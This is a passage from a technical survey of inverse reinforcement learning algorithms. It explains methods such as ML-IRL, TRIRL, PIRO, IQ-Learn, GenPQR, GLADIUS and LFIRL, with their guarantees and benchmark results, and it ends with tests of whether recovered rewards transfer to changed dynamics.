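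The values from the previous reward are usually a good guess at the new values, since the outer loop changes the reward only a little at a time. However, the shaped reward should stay inside the planner, because if the outer loop returned it as the answer, that answer would include the potential.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, get a shaped reward without any planning. The logarithm of the expert's policy is a shaped version of the true reward, so the logarithm of a cloned policy approximates such a reward. Their method, CoPT-AIL, first clones the expert, then starts adversarial imitation with the clone as the initial policy and its log-probabilities as the initial reward.

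Contrary to what Ho and Ermon expected, several groups have found that starting GAIL from a cloned policy hardly helps, because the policy quickly gets worse once adversarial training begins. Xu and colleagues explain this with a bound that has separate terms for errors in the initial policy and the initial reward. Cloning reduces the policy error, but training with a random initial reward can still make a good policy less like the expert's.

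The error in the initial reward depends only on how well that reward predicts the expert's lead in expected return over the initial policy. Shaping doesn't change this lead. For example, the operator of the two-pad robot has an expected return of 0.622 under the true reward, and a robot that presses buttons at random has 0.5. With log π as the reward, the returns are −1.326 and −1.448, so the lead is 0.122 in both cases.

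With n states, k actions, N recordings and M updates, the pretrained reward adds an error of at most order $CnkT^2/(MN)$, ignoring logarithms. Here C is the largest ratio between how often the clone visits a state and how often the expert does, which can be very large if the clone strays into states the expert hardly ever visits. In the version that Xu and colleagues analyse, the pretrained reward guides only the first policy update, because the outer loop then picks a new reward from scratch. A neural network changes more gradually, so the benefit of pretraining may last longer, but the theorem covers only finite tables.

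On eight simulated control tasks with three runs each, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as FILTER, HyPE and the other methods tested. Pretraining only the policy was about as slow as not pretraining at all. These tests measured imitation, not whether the method recovered the true reward. CoPT-AIL starts from the reward that transferred no better than a behavior-cloned policy, and its adversarial phase has no mechanism for removing the shaping potential from that reward.

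### One policy step for each reward step

An inner loop that keeps its previous policy and values may need only one update before the reward changes again. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, build an algorithm called ML-IRL on this idea. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute the soft values of the current policy under the current reward.
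2. Improve the policy once, by making the probability of each action proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$.
3. Draw one recorded trajectory and one from the new policy, and adjust the reward to favour the recorded one.

Step 3 is the same update as in the nested method, except that the policy is not quite optimal for the current reward, so the gradient is slightly wrong.

The error stays under control if the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to keep up. Let $e_j$ be the largest error in the soft values at iteration j. Zeng and colleagues show that

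$$e_{j+1}\le\gamma e_j+2L\,\|\theta_{j+1}-\theta_j\|,$$

where L measures how strongly the soft values depend on the reward weights θ. Each policy update shrinks the old error by a factor of γ, and each reward update adds a new error in proportion to its size. If every reward update has size s, the error settles at or below $2Ls/(1-\gamma)$. Algorithms that combine a fast update with a slow one in this way have two time scales.

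The two-pad robot shows what happens when the slow reward update is too fast. Its inner loop is even cruder than ML-IRL's because it does only one sweep of the soft Bellman equation for each reward, though it keeps the values from the previous sweep. The policy therefore always responds to the previous reward instead of the current one.

| Step size | Full solution for each reward | One sweep for each reward |
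| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Converges steadily | Converges steadily, within 0.001 after 16 updates |
| 4 | Converges steadily, within 0.001 after 11 updates | Overshoots to 1.24, then converges |
| 10 | Overshoots slightly, then converges | Oscillates forever |

With a step size of 2, the lower-compute version needs 16 sweeps in total. Because it keeps the old values, it succeeds where single sweeps starting from zero failed.

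Zeng and colleagues prove that, over M iterations with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt M$, the average error in the policy's log-probabilities and the average squared gradient both shrink like $1/\sqrt M$. Halving them therefore takes four times as many iterations. The proof assumes exact soft values, a reward that changes smoothly with its weights, and an environment where the effect of the starting state fades quickly under every policy.

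The gradient is guaranteed to approach zero. With a linear reward, the likelihood therefore approaches its maximum, but with a neural network the algorithm may stop at a lower likelihood. Zhang and colleagues later proved global convergence for very wide networks, but at a much slower rate. The practical version replaces the exact soft values with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, so the bound on the policy's error no longer applies.

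Given one recording per task, ML-IRL reached 80% to 98% of the expert's score on five locomotion tasks and beat GAIL on all of them. ML-IRL also learned a state-only reward on a healthy ant. A policy trained with that reward for an ant with two disabled legs scored 188, compared with 130 for AIRL's reward and 320 for the true reward.

### Why adversarial training can go in circles

GAIL also alternates small updates of the policy and the reward, but it does not slow the reward updates to let the policy catch up. The robot example shows one way this can go wrong. Suppose the reward on pad B is θ, the robot heads for B with probability p, and there is no entropy bonus. Each round adds h(0.622 − p) to θ and hθ to p, where h is the step size. The solution is p = 0.622 and θ = 0.

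If p starts too low, θ rises and p follows. When p reaches 0.622, θ is still positive, so p keeps rising. θ then falls below zero and drives p back down past 0.622. When both updates happen at once, each round multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. With h = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 rounds, until p reaches 0 or 1. An entropy bonus dampens this oscillation by pulling p towards one half.

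Another problem is that a neural network discriminator's output is reliable only near the latest policy, whose data it was trained on. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) points out that training the discriminator better can make GAIL worse. A nearly perfect discriminator has a sharp boundary between the expert's data and the learner's, and gives the learner little indication of how to improve. Designers therefore have to balance the training of the discriminator and the policy by hand, and the right balance differs from task to task.

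### Small steps that stay exact

Diwan and colleagues propose a method, TRIRL, that takes small policy steps but keeps the policy exactly soft-optimal for the current reward, at least in theory. Suppose that π is soft-optimal for r. The first step is to propose a new reward,

$$\tilde r=r+\epsilon(u-r),\qquad u=\beta\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi},$$

where ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. The target u is positive where the expert goes more often than the learner and negative where it goes less often. The constant β sets the importance of matching the expert relative to entropy. Oleg Arenz and colleagues had shown in 2016 that this change improves the same objective as dual ascent, but their method had to solve for the optimal policy after every change.

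TRIRL instead looks for a new policy π′ close to the old one, in what optimisers call a trust region. It maximises reward plus entropy minus a penalty η for the divergence between the two policies:

$$H(\pi')+\rho_{\pi'}\cdot\tilde r-\eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi'}\big[\log\pi'(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

Here the average is a discounted sum over the steps that π′ takes. The average of −log π′ is the entropy of π′, so we can rewrite the objective as

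$$(1+\eta)H(\pi')+\rho_{\pi'}\cdot\big(\tilde r+\eta\log\pi\big).$$

Dividing by 1 + η does not change which policy is best, so the new policy is soft-optimal, with no penalty, for the reward $(\tilde r+\eta\log\pi)/(1+\eta)$.

Since π is soft-optimal for r, log π equals r plus a shaping term. Shaping does not affect the soft-optimal policy, so we can replace log π with r:

$$\frac{\tilde r+\eta r}{1+\eta}=r+\frac{\epsilon}{1+\eta}(u-r).$$

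This is the proposed update with a step of ε/(1 + η) instead of ε. The policy that is optimal for the larger reward change while staying near the old policy is therefore fully optimal for a smaller change in the same direction. TRIRL keeps the smaller change, so the next iteration again starts with a policy that is optimal for the current reward.

For example, suppose the two-pad robot starts with a zero reward and random button presses, and the proposed reward is 1 on pad B. With η = 1, the new policy heads for B with probability 0.562, compared with 0.622 for the soft-optimal policy under the proposed reward. Since 0.562 is the soft-optimal probability for a reward of 0.5 on B, TRIRL records 0.5 as its new reward.

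In theory, every iteration improves both the objective and the match with the expert, provided that the ratio of the occupancy measures and the solution of the penalised problem are both exact. The theorem does not cover how long it takes to find that solution, although searching near the old policy should be easier than starting from scratch.

### TRIRL with neural networks

In a large environment, TRIRL trains a classifier to estimate log(ρ_E/ρ_π), as adversarial methods do, but it adds a fraction of that estimate to the existing reward instead of using the latest classifier as the whole reward. TRIRL therefore benefits from an accurate classifier. On the ant task, it did well whether the classifier got a tenth as many training steps as the policy or 20 times as many, while GAIL's score varied widely.

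The reward becomes a weighted sum of all the classifiers trained so far, and storing them all would eventually fill the computer's memory. TRIRL keeps the most recent ones and approximates the rest with a single network. The weights of old classifiers shrink at every update, so errors in this network matter less over time.

The version closest to the theory adds the penalty with a chosen η. The main version instead limits how far the policy may move in each state and calculates η from that limit. Since η differs between states, the main version uses the largest value, which makes the reward step smaller than necessary. This departs from the theorem but makes training more stable.

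Diwan and colleagues tested TRIRL on five standard locomotion tasks, a four-legged robot, and a humanoid robot that had to walk and run like a person in motion-capture recordings. They ran each method with 20 random seeds. The table shows a combined score, scaled so the expert gets 1. The score averages the middle half of the results, so a few very good or bad runs have little effect.

| Method | Combined score |
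| --- | --- |
| TRIRL, main version | 0.79 |
| TRIRL, penalty version | 0.63 |
| GAIL | 0.33 |
| LSIQ | 0.18 |
| AIRL | 0.17 |
| AMP | 0.12 |
| NEAR | 0.10 |

TRIRL scores 2.4 times as high as GAIL, which is the best of the five earlier methods in the table. Diwan and colleagues tested a sixth, successor feature matching, only on the five standard tasks. It was about level with TRIRL on Half-Cheetah (1.07 against 1.05) and behind on the other four. Performance was poor when they gave GAIL the same limit on policy changes, or when they left out the correction to the reward step. The correction therefore seems to matter more than small policy steps alone.

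TRIRL was slower than GAIL on the ant task, where a million steps took 71 to 82 seconds, depending on how many classifiers it kept, compared with 51 for GAIL. At that rate, a run of 30 million steps takes about 40 minutes instead of 26. TRIRL also used an average of 7.6 GB of graphics memory, compared with 1.1 GB for GAIL. It saves computation compared with a nested method that would train a complete policy for every reward.

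With neural networks, TRIRL loses its guarantee of steady improvement, because the classifier, the fitted reward and the policy are all approximate. It may fail to converge if the policy can change too much at each step, and may converge very slowly if that change is limited too strictly. Even in the ideal case, the reward it finds may contain an unknown potential.

### Limiting the reward step instead

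Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, limit changes in the reward instead of the policy. Near the current weights, they approximate the log-likelihood of the expert's actions by how much more reward the expert earns than the current policy. They prove that the log-likelihood at the new weights is at least this approximation minus a constant times the largest change in any reward. Choosing the weights that maximise this lower bound therefore never reduces the likelihood, provided that the inner loop finds the exact optimal policy for each new reward.

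The guarantee that the likelihood never falls is weaker than it looks, because the reward never changes. If no reward changes by more than x, the approximation can improve by at most 2x/(1 − γ), since the occupancies of the expert and the learner each sum to 1/(1 − γ). But C is always greater than 2/(1 − γ), so the penalty always exceeds the gain, and the best choice is to leave the reward as it is. For the two-pad robot with rewards of at most 1, changing a reward by x gains at most 4x, while the penalty is about 210x.

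The practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), replaces C with a much smaller number, which it raises when the reward changes more than a chosen target and lowers when the reward changes less. It also replaces the exact policy with several rounds of soft actor-critic. With these changes the reward can move, but the theorem no longer applies, and it wouldn't apply even if neural networks added no errors of their own.

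PIRO nevertheless worked well. With one recording per task, it beat the expert's score on four of five locomotion tasks and reached 93% of it on the fifth, Hopper. In the largest of three mazes, it scored 8.8, compared with 11.5 for the expert and 3.4 for the next-best method. With ten recordings of a robot hand turning a pen, it scored 254, far below the expert's 1,062 but well above the best alternative's 44. Each iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, about as long as ML-IRL's and far longer than GAIL's 3 to 14. Chen and colleagues argue that PIRO makes up for this because its steadier training needs fewer iterations.

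The published scores do not settle which method is best. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, FILTER scored below zero on Ant and HyPE reached less than half of the expert's score, but each had only one recording instead of the 25 and 64 in the original papers. Diwan and colleagues did not include ML-IRL or PIRO in their comparison. An engineer may do better to choose by what each method needs:

| Method | Needs | Proven in theory | What neural networks leave open |
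| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FILTER | A simulator that can start in any recorded state | Loss of at most $\epsilon T^2$ or $\epsilon' T$, whichever is smaller | Whether training makes either error small |
| HyPE | Interaction with the environment, but no resets | Loss shrinks like $T^2/\sqrt M$ | Whether the Q-functions meet the conditions |
| HyPER | An accurate learned model | Loss grows with $T^2$ and the errors in policy and model | How large those errors are |
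| CoPT-AIL | Enough recordings for a good clone | A smaller initial reward error in finite tables | The whole bound |
| ML-IRL | Accurate soft values and slow reward updates | Gradient approaches zero, and a linear reward reaches the maximum likelihood | Accuracy of the soft values and the global maximum |
| TRIRL | An accurate classifier and an exact search near the old policy | Every iteration improves the objective | Steady improvement |
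| PIRO | A reliable policy optimiser and fresh runs of each policy | Nothing for the practical version | Steady improvement |

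## Recovering a reward without the loop

The faster methods above still update a policy whenever the reward changes. Someone who only wants the reward can avoid this, because the recordings already come from a policy, the expert's own. A classifier can estimate how often the expert takes each action in each state. In the formula derived earlier,

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],$$

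that leaves only the values and the transitions to find. If an anchor action or some other outside knowledge fixes the values, the reward needs to be computed only once.

### Hotz and Miller's estimator

The economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced this approach in 1993. In the version Kang describes, the analyst finds the state values by simulating the imaginary agent from the anchor-action proof. This agent always takes the anchor action and receives that action's reward minus the logarithm of the expert's probability of choosing it. Simulating the expert's choices would solve a different equation.

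Suppose an observer knows that pressing move earns 0 on pad A and 1 on pad B. The imaginary robot presses move on every step, so it alternates between the pads, collecting 0.474 each time on A and 1.974 each time on B. Starting from A, its discounted total is 0.474 + 0.987 + 0.119 + 0.247 + … = 1.948, which is the correct soft value. Starting from B, it is 2.948. The formula then gives a reward of −0.974 + 1.948 − 0.974 = 0 for staying on A and −0.474 + 2.948 − 1.474 = 1 for staying on B.

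Some problems, such as deciding when to replace a bus engine, need no simulation. A bus with a new engine has the same future whatever the mileage of the old one. If replacement is the anchor and always costs the same, the value of a bus is a constant minus the logarithm of the probability that the manager replaces its engine. The analyst still must know how mileage grows when the manager keeps the engine, because the recovered reward for keeping it depends on the value of the next state.

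The method's main weakness is that it needs a transition model. Kang notes that for a continuous state with m dimensions, the error in a standard transition estimate shrinks like $N^{-c/m}$, where N is the number of recorded steps and c depends on smoothness. With c = 1 and six dimensions, halving the error takes 64 times as much data. The error then compounds over the simulation, which has to run well past 100 steps when γ = 0.99 because the first 100 carry only 63% of the total weight.

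In 2012, Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd removed the inner loop in a different way. Their optimiser chooses the reward weights and state values together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with the soft Bellman equation as a constraint. The values may violate the equation during the search but must satisfy it at the end, so the computer doesn't solve it exactly for rewards that it will discard. The robot problem with one unknown weight has three unknowns and two constraints. The coarsest grid for the three-joint arm has a million values and a million constraints, and writing down those constraints still requires the transition probabilities.

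### IQ-Learn

Divyansh Garg and colleagues introduced IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning) in 2021. It trains a single function Q and defines the reward by rearranging the soft Bellman equation:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_Q(s')\big],\qquad V_Q(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Any Q is then automatically the soft-optimal Q-function for its own reward $r_Q$, so no inner loop has to find it. In the form that Kang gives, training maximises

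$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[r_Q(s,a)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_Q(s_0)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\tfrac14 r_Q(s,a)^2\big].$$

The first term is the expert's average reward, and the second subtracts what a soft-optimal policy would achieve, including its entropy bonus. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the values of later states cancel, so the two terms together equal the average log-probability of the expert's actions. Behavioural cloning maximises the same quantity, so IQ-Learn is behavioural cloning with a penalty on large rewards.

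Kang shows that the first two terms have the same values for every reward that fits, so only the penalty determines which one is selected. For the two-pad robot, a very weak penalty gives rewards of −0.31 for staying on A, 0.08 for leaving A, 0.30 for staying on B and −0.10 for leaving B. This is roughly the least-squares reward described earlier plus a constant, and it transfers just as poorly.

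Swamy and colleagues object to learning a Q-function first. A Q-function includes the effects of the environment's dynamics, so the algorithm uses data and computation to learn those effects and then has to remove them with a second regression, which introduces its own errors. They also doubt that the method would give consistent rewards for experts who work in environments with different dynamics.

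The robot example justifies this doubt. Suppose IQ-Learn gets a second set of recordings, which the same operator made after the buttons were swapped and the operator had adapted. Although the operator's reward has not changed, IQ-Learn now assigns 0.08 to pressing stay on A and −0.10 to pressing stay on B, where it previously assigned −0.31 and 0.30.

Later methods partly resolve the objection. A correct anchor gives the true reward under both wirings, so the inconsistency comes from using a penalty to select the reward, not from using a Q-function. The extra regression can also take little compute. But each environment still needs its own Q-function, whereas a conventional method can fit one reward to recordings from all of them.

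### Classification followed by regression

Using a classifier for IRL is an older idea. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes SCIRL, a method by Klein and colleagues that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features. The expert's Q-value for an action is then a weighted sum of the feature counts that follow the action, with the same weights. SCIRL trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions by scoring each action with this sum, and it uses the learned weights as the reward weights.

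*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* drops the restriction to known features. Its method, GenPQR (generalized policy-to-Q-to-reward), relies on the looser form of the anchor assumption, in which the analyst knows the average reward g(s) in each state under some policy μ. The method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the recorded actions to estimate $\log\pi(a\mid s)$.
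2. Estimate the Q-function of the policy μ for the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)$.
3. Subtract the average of Q under μ in each state, and add g(s).

Step 2 is ordinary policy evaluation. Starting with Q = 0, the algorithm sets the target for each recorded step to $\log\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)$ plus γ times the average of the current Q in the next state under μ. It fits a new Q to these targets by regression and repeats. The experiments used eight rounds with neural networks. For the robot, with move as the anchor, Q converges to −1.948 for both buttons on A and −2.948 for both on B. The two buttons on each pad are equally good, so stay earns the same as move, and the method returns the true reward.

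Repeated regression can fail badly, however. In an example adapted from Kang, state 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. The fitted value is θ in state 1 and 2θ in state 2. There is no reward, so the correct answer is θ = 0. If γ = 0.99 and 99% of the data come from state 1, each regression multiplies θ by 1.94, and an initial error grows about 760-fold in ten rounds.

GenPQR's guarantee therefore assumes that the recordings cover the states μ would reach and that the function class can closely approximate the target of each regression. Part of the error bound also grows with $1/\sqrt{p}$, where p is the probability of the expert's rarest action. If p is 1%, this factor is 10.

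The tests used a simulated environment with a five-dimensional state, five actions and γ = 0.9. The table shows results for 1,000 recordings of 10 steps each, averaged over 100 runs. DeepPQR, a 2020 method by Geng and colleagues, estimates values only from steps where the expert took the anchor action. Times are relative to GenPQR with a cloned policy.

| Method | Mean squared reward error | Correlation with true reward | Relative time |
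| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenPQR, cloned policy, neural networks | 0.37 | 0.81 | 1 |
| GenPQR, cloned policy, boosted trees | 1.07 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| GenPQR, AIRL policy, neural networks | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5.6 |
| DeepPQR, AIRL policy | 0.79 | 0.69 | 8.1 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 1.17 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 2.17 | −0.01 | 5.0 |
| log π from AIRL policy | 3.40 | 0.37 | 5.0 |

Training the AIRL policy took most of DeepPQR's time. Given the same policy, GenPQR took about a fifth as long to compute the reward. The comparison was unfair to the maximum-entropy and AIRL baselines, because the experiment used the maximum-entropy method's Q-function as if it were a reward, and AIRL's reward could not depend on the action. The experiment also gave GenPQR and DeepPQR a correct anchor.

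GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR grew with the number of actions. With 2,500 recordings, increasing the actions from 5 to 40 reduced the anchor steps from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5 because its regression uses every recorded step.

The known average can also come from a second dataset. A hospital might have records of patients' conditions and outcomes under standard care that don't list the treatments given. In a test with 20 actions, GenPQR's error was 0.443 with an anchor and fell to 0.210 when it used 5,000 extra recordings of states and noisy rewards instead. With the exact policy and average rewards, the error was 0.097, so just over half of the 0.210 came from estimating these two inputs.

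### Why squared errors need a correction

A more direct approach would be to train Q by gradient descent on how badly it violates the soft Bellman equation, instead of running a series of regressions. This is difficult because the equation averages over next states, but each recorded step shows only one.

For a known reward, the temporal-difference error of a recorded step is

$$\delta=r(s,a)+\gamma V_Q(s')-Q(s,a).$$

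Its average over next states is the Bellman error, which is zero for the correct Q. The average square of any random quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Since only $V_Q(s')$ varies here,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\delta^2\big]=\big(\text{Bellman error}\big)^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\big(V_Q(s')\big).$$

The last term is the double-sampling bias. More data does not remove it, and because it depends on Q, minimising the squared temporal-difference error generally gives the wrong Q.

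Suppose the robot's buttons fail 10% of the time. The values of the pads differ by 1, so the variance of the next value is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the bias is 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225. An algorithm can reduce this bias term by estimating the pads' values as closer together than they are. Even with unlimited data, exact action probabilities and the correct reward for move, it would estimate the difference as 0.94 instead of 1.

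In a simulator, the analyst could draw two independent next states for the same state and action and multiply the two resulting errors, which gives the squared Bellman error on average. Recordings rarely contain such pairs. GenPQR avoids the bias because it computes each regression target from the previous Q, so the variance of the targets doesn't depend on the function it is fitting.

### GLADIUS

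Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, estimate the bias and subtract it. They train a second function, ζ(s,a), to predict the value of the next state. The best prediction is the average value, and its mean squared error is exactly the variance, so

$$\big(\text{Bellman error}\big)^2=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\delta^2\big]-\gamma^2\min_{\zeta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[(V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a))^2\big].$$

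For the robot with unreliable buttons, the best prediction after a press aimed at B is 0.9 V(B) + 0.1 V(A). Its mean squared error is 0.09, and subtracting a quarter of that error removes the bias. If ζ is still inaccurate, this correction subtracts too much and underestimates the Bellman error.

Their algorithm, GLADIUS, repeats two updates:

1. Adjust ζ to predict $V_Q(s')$ more accurately on a batch of recorded steps.
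2. Adjust Q to make the recorded actions more probable and to reduce the corrected Bellman error on steps where the expert took the anchor action.

Step 2 can ignore the Bellman error for other actions because the action probabilities already determine their Q-values relative to the anchor's. After training, the reward is $Q(s,a)-\gamma\zeta(s,a)$. So ζ corrects the training of Q and then removes the effect of the dynamics from Q, which answers part of the objection by Swamy and colleagues. GLADIUS still alternates between updating Q and ζ, but it never trains a policy for a trial reward or estimates transition probabilities.

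Kang and colleagues prove that the statistical error in Q shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ with N recorded steps, and the optimisation error like $T^{-1/4}$ with T updates. Halving the optimisation error may therefore take 16 times as many updates. The proof requires that the functions can represent the correct answer and that training cannot get stuck at a bad answer. Very wide neural networks can meet the second condition if their weights stay close to their starting values.

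In the GLADIUS paper's tests on Rust's bus-engine problem and a version with a very large state space, GLADIUS matched or outperformed existing methods. The paper counts a method as scalable if it can handle at least 20¹⁰ states, or about 10 trillion, and rates the estimators of Rust, Hotz and Miller, and Su and Judd as unable to do so. But GLADIUS learns the level of Q only from steps where the expert takes the anchor action, so it may need a lot of data when that action is rare.

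### Slopes from a diffusion policy

Robots often have continuous actions, such as the force on each joint, and summing over all of them to compute V is impractical. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, start from a diffusion policy, a neural network that generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. To learn this, the network has to estimate in which direction a small change would make an action more typical of the expert. Since $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ and V does not depend on the action, this direction is also the slope of Q:

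$$\nabla_a\log\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla_aQ(s,a).$$

Their method, LFIRL, works in three stages, each of which uses the finished output of the one before:

1. Train a Q-network to match these slopes and to score expert actions slightly above nearby ones. Then train a value network on the result.
2. Add a number b(s) to the values in each state. The slopes say nothing about b, so LFIRL chooses it to keep the implied rewards small and to make the value zero once a task has ended.
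3. Train a reward network to predict $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

LFIRL trains the value network without summing over actions. It minimises the average of $e^{z}-z-1$ over actions from a reference policy, where $z=Q(s,a)-v$ and $v$ is the network's output. The derivative with respect to $v$ is zero when the average of $e^{Q(s,a)-v}$ is 1, which makes $v$ the soft value relative to the reference policy. Because the average is over that policy's actions, LFIRL needs a second dataset recorded with it.

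Stage 2 does not identify the true reward. Apart from the condition on finished tasks, it favors small rewards, as IQ-Learn does. It also squares a quantity that contains a single sampled next state, so double-sampling bias returns when the environment is random. Still, removing the offset made results worse on every task.

Chen and colleagues ran LFIRL and eight other methods on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand turning a pen, and Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The hours for LFIRL include training the diffusion policy.

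| Task | LFIRL, hours | Fastest other method, hours | IQ-Learn, hours | LFIRL, correlation with true reward | IQ-Learn, correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 | 6.88 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 | 10.10 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 | 10.88 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 | 13.72 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Push-T | 0.62 | 1.57 | 8.55 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
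| Pen | 1.71 | 3.79 | 14.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

LFIRL was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative. Its average correlation with the true reward was 0.77, compared with 0.69 for ML-IRL, the next best. IQ-Learn was slow partly because it too has to train a policy when actions are continuous. LFIRL returns only a reward, so anyone who wants a policy must then run reinforcement learning once. For the mazes and the kitchen, Chen and colleagues ran it in the original environment, so those experiments don't test whether the reward transfers to new dynamics. LFIRL did worse with fewer demonstrations because it learns Q mainly around the demonstrated actions.

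### Demonstrations of text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the state and action fully determine the next state. Kang points out that the double-sampling bias is then zero, so GLADIUS can train Q without ζ, and the reward is $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

A language model computes a score for every next token, and the softmax of these scores gives the token probabilities, so the scores can serve as Q and the logarithm of their summed exponentials as V. One pass over a demonstration gives both at every position. Supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning for text, uses the same pass, so adding an anchor term to its loss should take little extra computation. An adversarial method would also have to keep generating new text with the current model.

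Without an anchor, the rewards for individual tokens remain ambiguous, but the total reward for a finished text is almost completely determined. With γ = 1 and no reward after the end, adding up the formula at the start of this section over all tokens cancels every value except the first:

$$R(\text{text})=\log\pi(\text{text}\mid\text{prompt})+V(\text{prompt}).$$

If experts give one answer to a question 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, the reward for the first must be higher by log 10 ≈ 2.3. Supervised fine-tuning already estimates these probabilities, so scoring a text takes one more pass through the model and no further training.

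Dividing the total among the tokens requires an assumption, for example that ending the text at any point earns 0. End-of-text is then an anchor action, and the value of an unfinished text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the expert would stop there. But experts almost never stop in the middle of a sentence, so the estimates there would be unreliable.

For many uses the division doesn't matter, because shaping doesn't change how policies compare as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Adding a token always has the same effect, so the dynamics don't change for a model that writes a complete text on its own.

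A bigger problem is the assumption that experts choose each text with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If most people answering a question make the same mistake, the mistaken answer gets the highest reward. The soft-optimal method showed this weakness in Kim and colleagues' arithmetic test, where it usually failed to score the correct answer above a nearly correct one.

In a conversation, the next state includes a reply from a user or a software tool, which the model cannot predict with certainty, so training Q on the Bellman error again requires a correction such as ζ. The dynamics can also change between groups of users, and a reward learned from conversations with one group may lead to the wrong behaviour with another.

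## Testing a recovered reward

Imitation scores do not detect such a failure because they measure the learner's policy. Most papers on IRL report how close the learner's return came to the expert's during training, but even when the two are close, the final reward can be constant, as with GAIL, or useless under new dynamics, as with log π.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that the training score can be misleading. In the paper's maze, a moving point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. AIRL learned a state-only reward and a state-action reward, and the policies it trained alongside them scored −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). But after the two rewards were frozen, new policies trained on them scored −27 and −31.

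### Training a new policy from scratch

The least demanding test of a recovered reward is to freeze it and train a new policy on it from scratch. AIRL's rewards probably failed this test because they were accurate only near the states that AIRL's own policy visited. A new policy initially visits other states, where the reward can favor the wrong actions.

A bad result can also mean that reinforcement learning failed on a good reward. An engineer can check for this by running the same training on a reward that is known to work. In the maze, rewards learned from labelled examples and from comparisons between trajectories gave −5.5 and −5.6 after the same retraining, so the training algorithm was not the cause of the bad result. Without such a control, an engineer can compare the total recovered reward, plus any entropy bonus used in training, for the expert and the new policy. If the new policy's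 total is lower, the training algorithm has missed behaviour that the reward favours. If its total is at least as high but it does the task badly, the reward is wrong.

Diwan and colleagues ran this test on AIRL and on TRIRL, which keeps its policy close to optimal for the current reward. A score of 1 matches the expert, and the figure after ± is the spread between runs.

| Task | TRIRL, training | TRIRL, retrained | AIRL, training | AIRL, retrained |
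| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point Maze | 1.03 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.45 ± 0.12 | 0.35 ± 0.07 |
| Ant | 0.91 ± 0.17 | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.59 ± 0.25 | 0.10 ± 0.13 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.83 ± 0.19 | 0.70 ± 0.24 | 0.39 ± 0.14 | 0.08 ± 0.28 |
| Hopper | 0.49 ± 0.16 | 0.36 ± 0.13 | 0.68 ± 0.11 | 0.12 ± 0.11 |

On Hopper, AIRL scored higher than TRIRL in training, but its reward was worse. TRIRL also lost nearly a third of its score on Ant. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because this version of TRIRL used a reward that was linear in a set of features, and Diwan and colleagues report that such restrictions can greatly improve the reward.

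Retraining in the same environment catches a constant reward but not shaping, so log π passes.

### Changing the dynamics

To detect a hidden potential, an engineer has to retrain in an environment with different dynamics. Diwan and colleagues flipped the maze, disabled the ant's front legs, and made the cheetah run against a 5 metre-per-second wind or under Martian gravity. They also tested NEAR, another method said to learn a reward that can be optimised from scratch.

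| Changed environment | TRIRL | AIRL | NEAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point Maze, flipped | 0.96 ± 0.001 | 0.06 ± 0.64 | 0.29 ± 0.13 |
| Ant, legs disabled | 0.89 ± 0.12 | 0.42 ± 0.25 | 0.33 ± 0.18 |
| Half-Cheetah, wind | 0.63 ± 0.29 | 0.16 ± 0.25 | 0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Half-Cheetah, Mars gravity | 0.30 ± 0.13 | −0.10 ± 0.06 | −0.06 ± 0.12 |

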